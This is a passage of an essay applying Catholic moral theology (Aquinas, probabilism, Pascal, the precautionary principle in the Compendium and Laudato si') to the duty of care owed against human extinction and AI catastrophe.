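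In the 2022 chapter, Riedener turns to Immanuel Kant to reach readers who don't share Aquinas's beliefs. Kant thought that human beings have a special worth and a duty to develop their abilities. This widens the audience a good deal, though it won't persuade utilitarians, who already have other reasons to want humanity to survive.

### Would God let it happen?

Some Christians may think precautions unnecessary because a loving and all-powerful God would not allow humanity to destroy itself. Riedener replies that even if every accident accords with God's will, Christians ought to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Faith may comfort them about how things will turn out in the end, but it is no reason to believe that their brakes will work.

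He then asks whether extinction might be a special case. After the flood in Genesis, God promises that floodwaters will never again destroy all life. The promise does not cover other causes, and the book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before the earth and the heavens disappear. Riedener thinks scripture has far more passages about a grim end than about a boundless and glorious future.

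Dominic Roser, one of Riedener's fellow editors, puts more weight on letting go of control. He cites Gideon, whom God told to go to war with 300 men when 32,000 were available, and suggests that the lifespan of humanity may be God's business and not ours. Riedener finds this position unstable because he thinks God's existence calls either for ordinary caution or for none at all, and he can't see why it would justify only slightly less. Roser grants that Christianity also clearly endorses planning and initiative, so the two may not differ much in practice.

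Aquinas has a more direct answer to the objection. In New Advent's text of his discussion of tempting God, he cites a commentary on Deuteronomy which holds that people tempt God when they could use ordinary means but take a needless risk to see whether God will rescue them. Aquinas excuses preachers who travel without supplies because they do it to be freer for their work, and Gideon had a direct command. A company that skipped an affordable safety test and trusted in providence would have neither excuse.

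Piotr Wygnanski, a Catholic priest at Durham University, argues in *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that trust in providence must now go together with the knowledge that human choices could end the species. He reasons by analogy that humanity, like a person, can fail to live out the vocation God intends for it. He draws on theologians who think that the date of Christ's return is not fixed and depends partly on what people do, and he cites the early Christian writer Tertullian's prayer for the end to be delayed. He also notes that Aquinas thought a universe without human beings was an impossible supposition, which makes it harder to use Aquinas to argue against extinction.

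A reader who had grown up Catholic and left the Church objected that the creeds say Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, so some people must still be alive when he comes. Wygnanski replied that believers have always combined providence with the freedom to fail, and that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the street. The reader answered that the cases differ because scripture says some individuals will be lost but doesn't say the whole species might be. The reader seems to have the stronger interpretation of the texts, but this makes little practical difference. Even if God has promised that some people will be alive at the end, billions could die before then, and others owe them due care.

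Wygnanski's later article, *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future* (2024), addresses a different problem: people may accept that they should protect future generations and still not do it. Self-interest, sympathy and group loyalty all weaken when the beneficiaries are strangers who may never exist. He draws on the theology of Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. Ratzinger compared a perfect earthly future to the fruit that hung just out of Tantalus's reach, because the people who make sacrifices for it never enjoy it. Eternal life, by contrast, can already enter the present, and Wygnanski thinks it unites believers with people not yet born. He says he is trying to supply a motive, not prove a duty. He also says that people can see the value of prudently avoiding catastrophe without accepting longtermism, the view that improving the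 very long-term future is a key moral priority.

### How much care is enough?

This leaves open how much care is due. In a footnote, Riedener argues that Aquinas's treatment of unforeseen consequences excuses too much. He says that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if it would kill someone below in only 5% of cases. Since Aquinas had no concept of expected value, Riedener thinks modern readers would interpret the doctrine using that concept or a related one.

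This conclusion may be too hasty, because Aquinas excuses rare consequences only when the person did not foresee them. Riedener takes "foreseen" to mean known with certainty, but in the Dominicans' translation, Aquinas speaks of a man who foresees that many evils "may follow". Anyone who throws stones from a cliff above a footpath can foresee that they may hit someone. Like Lamech, the thrower has also not taken care to avoid killing anyone. Aquinas can therefore condemn him without calculating anything.

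Expected value would also be hard to apply to human extinction, where Riedener most needs it. Someone could arrive at the 5% by counting walkers on the path, but extinction has no past cases to count. Riedener instead cites an informal poll of risk experts that put the chance of extinction this century at 19%, a British government review of climate economics that assumed 9.5% over a hundred years, and a report that gave 5% to 10% for climate change, nuclear war and AI together.

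Much of due care doesn't depend on likelihoods. Before throwing a stone off a cliff, a careful person looks over the edge, shouts a warning, and asks whether the throw is necessary. These precautions take almost no effort, so they are due whether the chance of hitting someone is 5% or 0.5%. The story of the ox also illustrates the duty to act on a serious warning. Lamech's case suggests that people who can't tell what they are aiming at should wait until they can. An outsider wouldn't need to know any probabilities to check whether someone had met any of these standards.

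Likelihood matters again when a precaution is expensive. Suppose a crew has to clear loose rock from a cliff above a village road. They have put up signs and posted a lookout, and the only further precaution is to close the road for a day, which would cost the village €10,000 in trade. An economist who values a life at €5 million would find the closure worthwhile if it removed at least a 0.2% chance of a death (€10,000 divided by €5 million). Aquinas would not price the villagers' lives like this, but the crew still needs some idea of whether a death is a real prospect or a remote one, because if they closed the road for every conceivable accident it would never open. It might be enough to judge roughly whether this job is more dangerous than last year's, which everyone accepted. There may be no familiar case to compare with a technology that is the first of its kind.

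Riedener's strict duty runs into the same difficulty. If people had to avoid every risk of extinction, however slight and whatever the sacrifice, they would have to give up a great many technologies and might have nothing left for the poor. He avoids this by defining a careless risk as one that is unnecessary or too great for the good it serves. The duty not to be careless is then strict, but people have to weigh risks and benefits to find out what is careless. Riedener thinks this is easy in practice, because research and safety measures would reduce the risks without losing much of what the technologies promise. That is plausible for safety testing but less so for a long halt to AI development, and Wygnanski mentions the delay of possible benefits from AI as one of the drawbacks that make regulation difficult. Two conscientious people could take every precaution that sacrifices little and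 still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one thinks the remaining danger is serious and the other thinks it is remote.

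## Catholic rules for acting in doubt

Catholic moralists argued for more than two centuries about what conscientious people should do when they can't tell whether an action is allowed. Priests needed an answer because they had to tell people in confession whether they had sinned. The resulting rules are closer to a decision procedure than anything in Aquinas's treatise on prudence.

Suppose Church law forbids meat on Fridays, and a cook wonders whether the ban covers soup made with beef stock. Respected theologians disagree. Moralists called the stricter view the *safe* opinion, because anyone who follows it is certain to obey the law. They called the other view the opinion in favour of *liberty*. "Safe" here means safe from sin, which is sometimes but not always the same as safe from physical harm.

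An opinion was *probable* if it had serious reasons or authorities behind it. The word did not refer to a numerical likelihood, so both opinions about the soup could be probable at once. In 1911 John Harty wrote in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* that an opinion is "solidly probable" if the arguments for it could win the assent of many prudent people. Most probabilists thought five or six theologians were enough to make an opinion solidly probable, provided they were learned and prudent, had reached it independently rather than merely collecting other people's opinions, and had answered the arguments against it.

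### Five rules for a doubtful law

The main rules differ over how strong the lenient opinion must be before the cook may follow it.

| Rule | The cook may follow the lenient opinion if it is… | History |
|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | certain or, in a milder version, most probable | Alexander VIII condemned the strictest version in 1690 |
| Probabiliorism | more probable than the strict opinion | The Dominican order urged it on its members in 1656 |
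| Equiprobabilism | about as probable as the strict opinion | Alphonsus Liguori adopted it around 1762 |
| Probabilism | solidly probable, even if the strict opinion is more probable | The common view until about 1638, and again in the 19th century |
| Laxism | even slightly probable | Innocent XI condemned it in 1679 |

The Dominican friar Bartolomé de Medina set out probabilism in 1577, in a commentary on Aquinas. Its defenders had a serious argument, although the doctrine can sound like permission to do what is probably wrong. They held that a law binds people only once the lawgiver has made it known. If learned and careful people still disagree about whether the ban on meat covers beef stock, the lawgiver has not made that clear, and the cook is free to use it. The probabilists' maxim was that a doubtful law does not bind. Their critics replied that this argument assumes its conclusion.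 When the lenient opinion is respectable but weaker, the lawgiver has only *probably* failed to make the law clear, and the dispute is about whether such a law binds.

Probabilists also argued that ordinary people can't tell which of two solidly probable opinions is more probable, so a rule that relies on the comparison is useless to them. This resembles the complaint that nobody can give a well-founded probability of AI catastrophe. Equiprobabilists answered the probabilists that the comparison matters only when one opinion is clearly and notably stronger, and that experts have often already made the comparison.

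Liguori, an Italian bishop and later saint, defended probabilism before he turned to equiprobabilism. His later view uses the property maxim that, in doubt, whoever is in possession has the better claim. If the cook doubts whether the ban ever covered beef stock, liberty is in possession, and she may serve the soup when the two opinions are about equal. If she knows that the ban used to bind her and doubts whether an illness has released her from it, the law is in possession, and she must keep it until the case for release is stronger. Probabilists replied that liberty is always in possession, because only a free person can come under a law.

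### What the popes condemned in 1679 and 1690

In March 1679, under Innocent XI, the Holy Office (the Vatican department responsible for doctrine) condemned 65 lax propositions "as scandalous and in practice pernicious". The list appears in *Denzinger*, the standard collection of official Church texts. According to the third condemned proposition, people always act prudently when they rely on a probability, "however slight".

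One of the other condemned propositions allowed a priest to rely on a merely probable opinion about whether a sacrament was valid, and another allowed a judge to decide a case on the less probable opinion. According to a third, a foetus probably has no rational soul until birth, so no abortion is homicide. The Holy Office gave no separate reasons for condemning these, but in each case a mistake would harm someone other than the person deciding. The proposition about judges matters for public policy because a minister who licenses a dangerous technology, like a judge, makes a decision that puts other people at risk.

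Eleven years later the Holy Office condemned the opposite extreme, the view that people may not follow even the most probable opinion in favour of liberty. John Sinnich, an Irish theologian at Louvain, held this view. He belonged to the Jansenists, a severe movement within Catholicism. By his rule the cook would have to throw away the soup even if nineteen out of twenty theologians allowed keeping it. The condemnation, dated 7 December 1690, is in *Source of Catholic Dogma*, an English version of the same collection.

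The popes never imposed any of the three middle rules, though in 1680 Innocent XI ordered the head of the Jesuits to let members of the order write against probabilism. One member, Thyrsus González, had been trying to publish such a book since 1673. He became head of the order in 1687 but did not manage to publish it until 1694.

### The hunter and the shape in the bush

A hunter sees something move in a bush and can't tell whether it is a deer or a man. He has good reasons to think it is a deer, since deer are common there and walkers are rare. By the standards of the soup case his opinion is solidly probable, but he is still not allowed to shoot.

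Even probabilists accepted this limit. Harty lists three matters in which people may not act on a merely probable opinion: the validity of a sacrament, an end that someone is obliged to achieve, and the established rights of another person. The third covers the man in the bush, who has a right not to be shot. *Elements of Moral Theology* applies the rule about obligatory ends to medicine and forbids physicians to experiment on a patient if they already have a remedy.

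The argument for probabilism explains why the limit exists. Probabilists argue that an unclear law doesn't bind, so the cook is blameless even if she is wrong about the soup. But the law against killing innocent people is clear, and no matter how good the hunter's reasons were for thinking the man in the bush was a deer, the man will die.

The safer course binds the hunter because his mistake would harm someone else. People often describe the distinction as one between doubt about a law and doubt about a fact, but this is only roughly right. Probabilists let someone eat meat late on a Thursday night if it was solidly probable that Friday had not begun. That is also a doubt about a fact, but a mistake about the time would hurt nobody.

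Probabilists also forbade people to act on contradictory opinions whenever each was convenient. A priest who eats meat because Friday is probably over may not, on the same night, put off his Friday prayers because it is probably still Friday. A company would do something similar if it told investors that its AI would soon outperform most experts and told regulators that the same system was too limited to be dangerous.

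In *Living a Christian Life*, the theologian Germain Grisez sets two conditions under which a person must take the safe side. First, the person has a clear responsibility to pursue some good or avoid some harm, but is unsure of a fact that determines whether a certain action will fulfil it. Second, another morally acceptable action would fulfil it more surely. The hunter meets both conditions, because he knows he must not kill anyone and he can wait until he sees what is in the bush.

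Catholic moralists sometimes adjusted a duty to the strength of the doubt. If a man knows he borrowed €100 but isn't sure whether he repaid it, the prevailing view was that he owes at least a share in proportion to the doubt. If the evidence is evenly balanced, he pays €50, which is also the expected value of the debt. This works because money can be divided, unlike the hunter's decision whether to shoot.

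### "Mere probability" in *Evangelium vitae*

Pope John Paul II uses similar reasoning about embryos in his encyclical *Evangelium vitae* (1995). He believes that a human life begins at fertilisation and that genetics supports this, but in paragraph 60 he adds an argument for people who are not convinced. So much is at stake, he writes, that "the mere probability that a human person is involved" would justify prohibiting any intervention aimed at killing an embryo. He doesn't say how high the probability must be, and people can accept the argument while thinking the embryo is probably not a person.

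The case of the embryo is harder than that of the hunter. The hunter can walk up to the bush and look, but John Paul II concedes that no empirical data can establish the presence of a spiritual soul. A critic could therefore say that doubt about the embryo is partly about what counts as a person, which is closer to doubt about the moral law than to the hunter's doubt about a fact. AI catastrophe doesn't raise this problem, because whether a particular system would kill people if a company released it is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows how to answer it.

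The argument is also narrower than the phrase "mere probability" suggests when quoted alone, because it concerns interventions *aimed at killing*. AI developers don't aim to kill anyone, so using paragraph 60 against them requires a further argument that its reasoning extends from intended killing to dangerous work.

### Pascal and the Port-Royal *Logic*

Blaise Pascal, who helped found the mathematics of probability in 1654, attacked the moralists' kind of probability two years later in *The Provincial Letters*. A Jesuit tells the narrator that "a single very grave doctor may render an opinion probable". He adds that when two learned men disagree, both opinions are probable, and people may follow whichever suits them. The Jesuit recommends one opinion that he doesn't hold himself. He also repeats a compliment to the moralist Antonino Diana for making so many opinions probable that people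 no longer sinned by doing things that used to be sins.

Pascal was writing satire, and Alexander VII condemned the letters in 1657. The letters are unfair to the more careful probabilists, who wanted independent experts and good arguments. But Pascal was right that such a rule rewards people for looking for an expert who agrees with them. A company that wants to release a powerful model can find a distinguished computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is a fantasy. The narrator's own demand for certainty instead of probable opinions is no more useful, and it comes close to the rule that Alexander VIII condemned in 1690.

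Pascal's friends Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole took a different approach to uncertainty in their *Logic, or the Art of Thinking* (1662), usually called the Port-Royal *Logic* after an abbey associated with the Jansenists. In its last chapter, they complain that people consider the size of a harm or benefit but not its likelihood. They describe a princess who had heard of people dying under a collapsed roof and would not enter a house until someone had inspected the roof. They also discuss people who are terrified of thunder, although lightning kills at most one person in two million. They argue that fear of a harm should be in proportion to both its gravity and its probability.

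This is expected-value reasoning, though not by that name. In one of their examples, ten people each stake a crown and one of them wins all ten. Each player has nine chances in ten of losing one crown and one chance in ten of gaining nine. The game is fair because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. They also say it would be foolish to stake even twenty sous against a kingdom if winning required a child to produce the first twenty lines of the *Aeneid* by pulling letters at random from a printer's case.

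The *Logic* makes one exception, for eternal salvation. Salvation is an infinite good, so the smallest chance of it is worth more than everything in this world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic*, Arnauld and Nicole regarded this as their most important observation about judging the future. Human extinction would not qualify for the exception, because it would end life in this world and they treat worldly harms as finite, so they would still consider how likely it was.

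So a Catholic can't claim that the whole tradition avoids probabilities. But Arnauld and Nicole could get their probabilities from deaths by lightning or from the equal chances of ten players, and we have neither kind of evidence about AI catastrophe. Their example of the princess is still a useful warning that people who had to take the safer course against every danger they could imagine would spend their lives on precautions such as roof inspections.

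### How the rules compare with modern theories of moral uncertainty

Philosophers today use the term *moral uncertainty* for being unsure which moral view is right, and they disagree about how to act in that state. One popular proposal extends expected value to moral views by multiplying the seriousness of a possible wrong by the probability that it really is wrong. Suppose the cook gives a 20% chance to the view that the ban covers beef stock. She counts a breach as 100 units of wrong and the pleasure of the soup as 5 units of good. The expected wrong is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 5, so she should not serve the soup. Under a rival proposal, people should follow the moral view they find most credible. The cook is 80% confident that the soup is allowed, so she may serve it.

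Probabiliorism leads to much the same conclusions as this rival proposal. The method of multiplying resembles *compensationism*, a later Catholic system that never gained much support. Compensationists held that a doubtful law keeps some of its force, so acting against it requires a benefit that makes up for the danger of doing wrong. The benefit must be greater when the law is graver or more likely to apply. Probabilists objected that this leads back to tutiorism, because without such a benefit people could do only what was certainly allowed. They added that keeping one's liberty is itself a benefit.

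Probabilism has no close modern equivalent, since few philosophers would let people act against the view they find more likely just because the other view is respectable. It has one advantage under deep uncertainty: nobody has to measure how bad it would be to break a law. Its weakness is that it therefore treats grave and trivial laws alike.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021), in *Moral risk*, doubts that the hunter needs a special rule. If the shape has a 40% chance of being human, expected utility already rules out the shot, since no amount of venison is worth a 40% chance of killing someone. In a second case, the shape has a 70% chance of being a beast on its way to eat twelve villagers and a 30% chance of being a man. If the hunter fires, the expected loss is 0.3 of a life. If he doesn't, it is 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 lives. Pruss thinks the hunter should fire.

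A flat rule against shooting at anything that might be a man would give the wrong answer here. Grisez's version avoids this error because its second condition is not met. Holding fire is no longer a surer way to protect innocent life. But his rule then does not settle whether the hunter should shoot. He has to compare the dangers some other way, and in a real case he would not be given the probabilities.

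### Which rule governs a doubt about AI catastrophe?

Some moral doubts about AI, such as whether it is wrong to let a chatbot write a letter of condolence, resemble the one about soup. A Catholic who has looked into the arguments and found good ones on both sides may follow the lenient opinion.

AI catastrophe resembles the case of the hunter who is unsure whether his target is a man or an animal. The doubt is about what a given system will do, since nobody seriously doubts that killing billions of people through carelessness is wrong. Almost everyone who would die from a mistake had no part in the decision. A developer who points out that many serious researchers think the system is harmless is making a probabilist's argument in the kind of case that probabilists excluded.

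Even where probabilism applies, a person may act on the lenient opinion only after making every reasonable effort to remove the doubt, by weighing the arguments on both sides and consulting the authorities. A company that skipped an available safety test would therefore act wrongly under every rule in the table except laxism.

The hunter's rule also requires less precise probabilities than expected-value reasoning does. The hunter should hold his fire whether the chance of a man in the bush is 40% or 5%, so he doesn't have to know which it is. If the chance were one in a billion, he could shoot, since otherwise nobody could ever hunt. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. That figure is too weak to use in a calculation, but it suggests that many informed people don't consider the danger remote.

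A rule for acting in doubt needs a way to tell a real doubt from the princess's fear of roofs. Reversing the probabilists' standard could provide one. Moralists asked whether five or six learned people, thinking independently, had good and unrefuted arguments that an action was *allowed*. One could ask instead whether that many have such arguments that it is *dangerous*. The princess's fear fails this test because she has no particular reason to suspect any of the roofs. The danger from advanced AI seems to pass it. The test is imperfect because AI researchers read one another's work and are less independent than they look. Pascal would also point out that six experts can be found to support almost anything, so their arguments would have to count for more than their number.

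A developer who accepts that his system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster could argue that the only remaining doubt is about the law, not the facts. Moralists disagree about whether morality forbids imposing a 2% risk on others for the sake of large benefits, so he claims the liberty that goes with a doubtful law. The reply is that nobody may use a probable opinion against another person's established rights. I think this reply succeeds for a risk as large as 2% of killing billions of people, because nobody would let a stranger impose that on their family. It is less clear that it succeeds for much smaller risks, because people impose tiny risks of death on one another whenever they drive.

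Grisez's second condition also limits which cases the rule can settle. A company about to release a model could test it first, and testing is plainly the surer way to avoid killing people. Stopping development is different, because some people expect AI to cure diseases that will otherwise keep killing people. If they are right, stopping would also lead to deaths, and the choice starts to look like Pruss's case of the beast.

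### Surgery, travel and other risks that moralists accept

Someone could object that Catholic moralists have never required people to avoid every risk to life. Surgeons operate although some patients die in surgery, and bus drivers work although some buses crash. In *Evangelium vitae* itself, John Paul II accepts treatments for an embryo that don't carry disproportionate risks for it. He also accepts painkillers that may shorten a dying patient's life, because nobody wills the death, "even though for reasonable motives one runs the risk of it". In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez draws the general distinction between choosing a harm and accepting it as a foreseen side effect. On this view, AI developers resemble the surgeon more than the hunter.

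As the objection says, the safer course was never a ban on all risk, but risks are accepted only under certain conditions. John Paul II takes his rule about painkillers from Pius XII, who allowed them only "if no other means exist". A surgeon may attempt a dangerous operation when the disease is likely to kill the patient anyway, because neither choice is safe, but she may not operate if tablets would work as well. By the same standard, a company that wants to discover drugs should first ask whether a narrower and less dangerous system could do so.

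The person at risk is also usually the person who stands to gain. The patient hopes to recover and has agreed to the operation, and the passengers chose to get on the bus. Pedestrians didn't choose to have buses go past, but they use the roads too and can vote for lower speed limits. By contrast, most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill live in countries with no say over the companies building the systems.

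Surgeons and bus companies also have records of roughly how often things go wrong, and they learn from each failure. A hospital that loses one patient in fifty in a new operation can change the technique or give it up. Nobody could do the same after human extinction, so the first attempt would have to be safe enough without any failures to learn from.

These differences make a risk of catastrophe from AI much harder to justify than a risk from surgery, but the traditional conditions could still allow it if the danger were slight enough and the benefit great enough. Moralists left the comparison of danger and benefit to prudence, so people who disagree about the size of the danger can reach opposite verdicts, as they can about due care.

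## The precautionary principle in Catholic social teaching

Catholic moralists agreed that the hunter must hold his fire, but they left people to judge prudently when a danger is serious enough to stop a large and useful project. Environmental policymakers addressed the same problem in the 20th century with the precautionary principle, which the Church later adopted. The two main Catholic texts on the principle are paragraph 469 of the Compendium (2004) and a passage on decision-making in Pope Francis's *Laudato si'* (2015). Neither mentions AI, the subject of Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas*, but both concern decisions people must make before the evidence is complete.

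Defenders of the principle usually argue that people have often ignored early warnings. The Catholic moral theologian Monika Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, gives the example of asbestos. Governments took about half a century to act on the first clear and credible warnings, which date from 1898. Scientists recognised in the 1970s that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but states did nothing until the mid-1980s.

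### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". A government therefore can't dismiss a warning just because scientists are still arguing about it, but it can still decide that the proposed measure costs too much. Principle 15 also leaves open who has to prove what.

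In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. It also reverses the burden of proof, so that people who propose a dangerous activity have to show that it is safe. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from SEHN, the network that convened the meeting, gives their reasons: existing methods of risk assessment give new products the benefit of the doubt, and after an accident the victims have the hard job of proving what caused it.

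*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) classes the Wingspread statement among the strong versions of the principle, under which the possibility of severe damage justifies measures whatever they cost and however unlikely the damage is. That seems too harsh, because the Wingspread participants did not say to ignore costs, and they wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action".

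### Paragraph 469 of the Compendium

Paragraph 469 of the Compendium, in the chapter *On Safeguarding the Environment*, concerns authorities who have to decide about a health or environmental risk when the scientific data are "contradictory or quantitatively scarce", a situation close to deep uncertainty. The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace writes that it "may then be appropriate" to use the precautionary principle, which it understands as guidelines for managing uncertainty. The council says explicitly that using the principle does not mean applying rules.

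In the town that is short of water, one geologist warns that the limestone under the proposed dam may give way, and another disagrees. Under paragraph 469, the town would compare the risks and benefits of every alternative, "including the decision not to intervene". It would consider the new dam, the conventional dam, the rainwater tanks, and doing nothing, which would mean another summer of shortages. Any decision would be temporary. The town might forbid construction for a year, pay for test borings, and decide again when it had the results. It would also have to be open about how it reached the decision, which the Pontifical Council considers particularly important when the facts are uncertain and the solution is provisional.

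Precautions must also be "proportional with respect to provisions already taken for other risks". If the town lets families live below an old dam with known cracks, it can't demand that the new one be perfectly safe. This is close to requiring a procedure to treat like cases alike. The rule works badly if the town has been careless about the old dam, since equal carelessness about the new one would make nobody safer.

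The larger gap in paragraph 469 is that the Pontifical Council tells authorities to compare risks and benefits but doesn't explain how when the data are too scarce to support probabilities. Rough judgment is enough when one option is plainly worse than another, but otherwise authorities have a good list of alternatives and no way to rank them.

Paragraph 469 contains no quotations, unlike many paragraphs in the chapter, which quote popes or Church councils. It therefore rested only on the Pontifical Council's authority until 2015, when Pope Francis included its sentence about comparing alternatives in an encyclical.

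### What Francis adds in *Laudato si'*

Francis makes precaution part of a longer process. He wants people to assess a project's environmental impact from the beginning, free of economic and political pressure, and to keep monitoring it after the first decision. He also wants local people to have "a special place at the table", and everyone involved to ask what the project will accomplish, what the risks are, and who will pay the costs. When Francis quotes the Compendium on comparing alternatives, he stops just before the words "including the decision not to intervene". He doesn't explain the omission, which may be only for brevity.

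Paragraph 186 of Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato Si'* quotes Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and then adds a rule. If "objective information" suggests that serious and irreversible damage may result, the people in charge should halt or modify the project, even without indisputable proof. Anyone who still wants to proceed must bring "objective and conclusive demonstrations" that the activity will not seriously harm the environment or the people who live in it.

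This reversed burden doesn't follow from Rio, though Francis presents it as if it did. Principle 15 only stops governments from using uncertainty as a reason to put off protective measures. A government could obey it and still expect the villagers below a dam to show that the dam was dangerous. Francis's rule is close to Wingspread's, though it applies to fewer cases. Rio covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible, while Francis's test requires both. A chemical spill that makes a town ill for a month is serious but reversible, so it would count under Rio but might not under his rule. Human extinction is both serious and irreversible, so it would count under either.

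Pope Francis defends the principle because it protects vulnerable people, who have little ability to defend their interests or "to assemble incontrovertible evidence". This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on probabilities. A firm that wants to build a dam can afford test borings, but the farmers downstream can't. If the farmers had to prove the danger, the firm could get its way by not doing the tests. An AI company has a similar advantage over the public, because it controls access to the systems that outsiders would need to test.

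The English translation of paragraph 186 of *Laudato Si'* differs from the Spanish and Italian in ways that affect the rule. In English, Francis quotes the Rio Declaration as forbidding uncertainty to be used as a "pretext" for delay, where the declaration has "reason". A pretext hides someone's real motive, so an official who sincerely wanted more data could think the English sentence didn't apply to him. The Spanish has *razón* and the Italian has *motivo*, which both mean "reason", so the accusation of bad faith probably comes from the translator. The Spanish and Italian also refer to "effective" measures, without mentioning cost.

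Another difference matters more for when the rule applies. In English, it is enough for information to *suggest* that damage *may* result. The Spanish sets a higher bar, since the information has to lead people to foresee the damage (*lleva a prever*), and the Italian has the same expression. A developer who admits that his project might conceivably go wrong, but denies that anyone can foresee it, therefore has a better defence under the Spanish text than under the English.

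Francis adds that the rule doesn't mean opposing every innovation that could improve people's lives. He asks everyone involved to reassess when significant new information emerges. He repeats that the Church does not presume to settle scientific questions or to replace politics.

| | Compendium, paragraph 469 | *Laudato si'*, paragraphs 183–188 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A health or environmental risk on which data are contradictory or scarce | Possible damage that is both serious and irreversible |
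| Standard of evidence | None stated | "Objective information", short of indisputable proof |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned to anyone | On those who propose the activity |
| Permitted outcomes | Any alternative, including not intervening, after a comparison of risks and benefits | Halt the project, modify it, or consider alternatives; proceed if a conclusive demonstration shows no serious harm |
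| Review | Decisions are temporary and open to change as new facts emerge | Continued monitoring, and reassessment when significant new information appears |

### Do the two texts conflict?

The Pontifical Council allows a large benefit to count in favour of a risky project. Francis mentions no such benefit in paragraph 186, where a project that meets his condition for precaution has to stop or change until someone demonstrates that it is safe. The Pontifical Council warns that scientists can't quickly establish that a risk is absent. If that is right, a firm may need years to meet Francis's burden of proof, and will often abandon the halted project.

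Francis must have thought the two approaches were compatible, since he quotes the Compendium's comparison only two paragraphs before he reverses the burden of proof. He probably meant them for different cases. The comparison applies to environmental risks in general, and his examples include unforeseen noise and the loss of a view. The reversed burden applies where damage would be serious and irreversible. Catholic moralists made a similar distinction when they let the cook follow a probable opinion about soup but required the hunter to take the safer course.

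Paragraph 186 is also less rigid because it allows a project to be modified. The firm does not have to prove that its first design is safe if it can change the design so that the evidence no longer points to a disaster. The town can then consider benefits, for example by preferring the change that still gives it enough water.

This reading works unless every option threatens serious and irreversible harm. Suppose the drought is so bad that people will die if nobody builds a dam. Paragraph 186 puts the burden of proof on the "proposed activity", so the firm has to show that the dam won't kill anyone, but nobody has to show the same about going without it. *Precautions & nature* argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Francis avoids part of this objection because his trigger excludes minor and purely imaginary harms, but he has no answer for cases where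 halting the project would also meet the trigger. The town would have to go back to comparing alternatives, and it would need the words Francis left out, because the comparison has to include the deaths from drought.

Together, the two texts support a rule that neither states. If only one course threatens grave and irreversible harm, its supporters have to show that it is safe or change it, but if every course does, people have to compare the harms. Profit should not decide either case, since Francis says it can't be the only criterion, and both texts say that financial calculations of costs and benefits cannot protect the environment by themselves. This is an objection to counting only money, so an economist who also counted lives and species could accept it, though she would still lack the probabilities.

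Neither text defines how much "objective information" is enough to trigger precaution, though the phrase at least excludes purely imagined dangers. Philosophers who have developed formal versions of the principle try to set the threshold more exactly.

### The Church and genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops best show how the Church treats a new technology when the evidence is disputed. The Compendium accepts human intervention in nature, saying that nature is not "a sacred or divine reality that man must leave alone". People may modify living things if they respect the order and usefulness of those things. But they must assess the real benefits and possible risks, and where the effects could be widespread and long-lasting, it is "unacceptable to act lightly or irresponsibly".

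Most of the advice that follows in *On Safeguarding the Environment* concerns institutions. Poor countries should get fair terms of trade, be able to do their own research, and set up national agencies to manage the risks. Politicians should resist pressure from interest groups, and journalists should avoid both excessive enthusiasm and "unjustified alarmism". The Pontifical Council also rejects the idea that spreading the benefits of biotechnology is the only way to solve urgent problems of poverty.

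Eleven years later, Francis declined to make a general judgment about GM organisms because they differ so much from one another. He accepted that GM cereals had helped the economy in some regions, and that no conclusive proof existed that they harm people. He objected mainly to the changes that came with the crops. Land had ended up with a few owners, small farmers had lost their living, and a few companies were gaining control of seed production. He also thought the spread of GM crops was destroying complex networks of ecosystems. He asked for independent research and a fully informed debate that included farmers, consumers and people living near fumigated fields.

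Francis never mentions the precautionary principle when he discusses GM crops in *Laudato si'*, and he doesn't ask their producers to prove that they are safe. He could have argued for requiring such proof, since paragraph 186 does not accept a lack of conclusive proof of harm as a defence, and he believed that damage to ecosystems was already under way. He may have doubted that the damage was irreversible, or thought that the crops varied too much for one verdict. Either way, when he considered a specific technology, he weighed its good and bad effects much as paragraph 469 of the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* recommends. This makes *Laudato si'* harder to use as an argument for a blanket ban on a whole field of technology. His treatment of GM crops is weaker evidence about a technology that might kill everyone, because he was not discussing a danger of that size.

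Confusion about who spoke for the Church worsened the debate over GM crops. In May 2009 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences hosted a week of meetings on GM crops and food security. Biofortified's *PAS Study Week, Vatican City, 15-19 May 2009* (2010) records that participants looked at how the technology could benefit the poor. Some newspapers reported that the Vatican had endorsed GM crops. The priest Sean McDonagh objected in *Did the Vatican endorse GM crops?* (2009) that "the spinning has already begun".

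The Vatican's press office later pointed out that only seven of the forty participants belonged to the Academy, which had about eighty members, according to VIS (2010), the Vatican's news service. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, also notes in its *Conclusions of the Study Week on Biotech Crops and Food Security* (2010) that the Vatican was not involved in the study week's conclusions. A company that quoted scientists from a Vatican meeting as proof that the Church approved of its AI would make the same mistake as the newspapers.

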